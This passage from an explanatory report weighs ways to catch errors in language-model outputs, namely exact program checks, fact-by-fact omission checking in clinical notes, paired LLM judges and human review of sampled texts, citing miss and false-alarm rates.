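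Ordinary programs can check some details exactly. A program can list the numbers in a source and its translation and report any that don't match. It can also look up whether a cited article of law exists, which would have caught one of the faults in the Polish drafts. Fluent text doesn't cause a program to overlook a wrong digit. But comparing numbers raises false alarms when a translation legitimately converts times or units, and it misses correct numbers in the wrong places. If a translation swaps the doses of two medicines, the two lists are still identical. Matching names has similar problems with spelling and transliteration, and a list of words can't show whether a "not" applies to the right verb.

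The Polish team's own system seems to divide the work well between language models and a program. The models extracted dates, fees and similar details from descriptions of 101 cases, and the program then calculated the deadline for each appeal. GPT-4.1 extracted the details with an average accuracy of about 98%. The program can't correct a date that the model misread, but anyone can check its calculation.

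Fact-by-fact checking extends this to statements that a program can't compare. It has the best evidence of any remedy for omissions, but its results depend heavily on the final decision rule. Fox and colleagues also tried a simple version that listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that didn't fully cover them. It flagged 98.7% of complete notes, because no real note includes every fact. With a threshold on the same scores, it detected 20.9% of omissions with a 10.0% false alarm rate.

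Their full pipeline, which flags only missing critical facts, would catch 25 of the 100 omissions in the flagging example and wrongly flag 24 sound notes. The single prompt would catch 12 more, but clinicians would have to read 44 more notes to find them. The pipeline's flags are also quicker to check because each one names the missing fact. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and an ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. However, the physician was a co-author of the study, and ten notes is a small sample.

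Adding a second judge helps if it misses different errors. Two judges that each miss 40% of severe errors would together miss 16% if their misses were independent, but still 40% if they missed the same ones. On translations, three models together found more severe errors than a human expert did. False alarms can also add up, so two judges that each wrongly flag 6% of sound texts could together flag up to 12%. It is reasonable to send a text for human review when the judges disagree. Their agreement is only weak evidence that a text is safe until someone has measured how often they miss the same planted errors.

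Human review remains necessary wherever a missed error could do serious harm and the judge's miss rate for that error is high or unknown. It works best if the reviewer can see the source and, for a flagged text, the exact fact in question. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the texts that pass, ideally without knowing the judge's verdict, because this is the only way to find out what the judge misses in live use. The sample will still understate the problem, because reviewers miss errors too. In the flagging example, about seven of every 100 notes that pass have an omission, and a clinician who catches 30% of omissions would find two of them. Planting a few known errors in the sample would show how many the reviewers miss.
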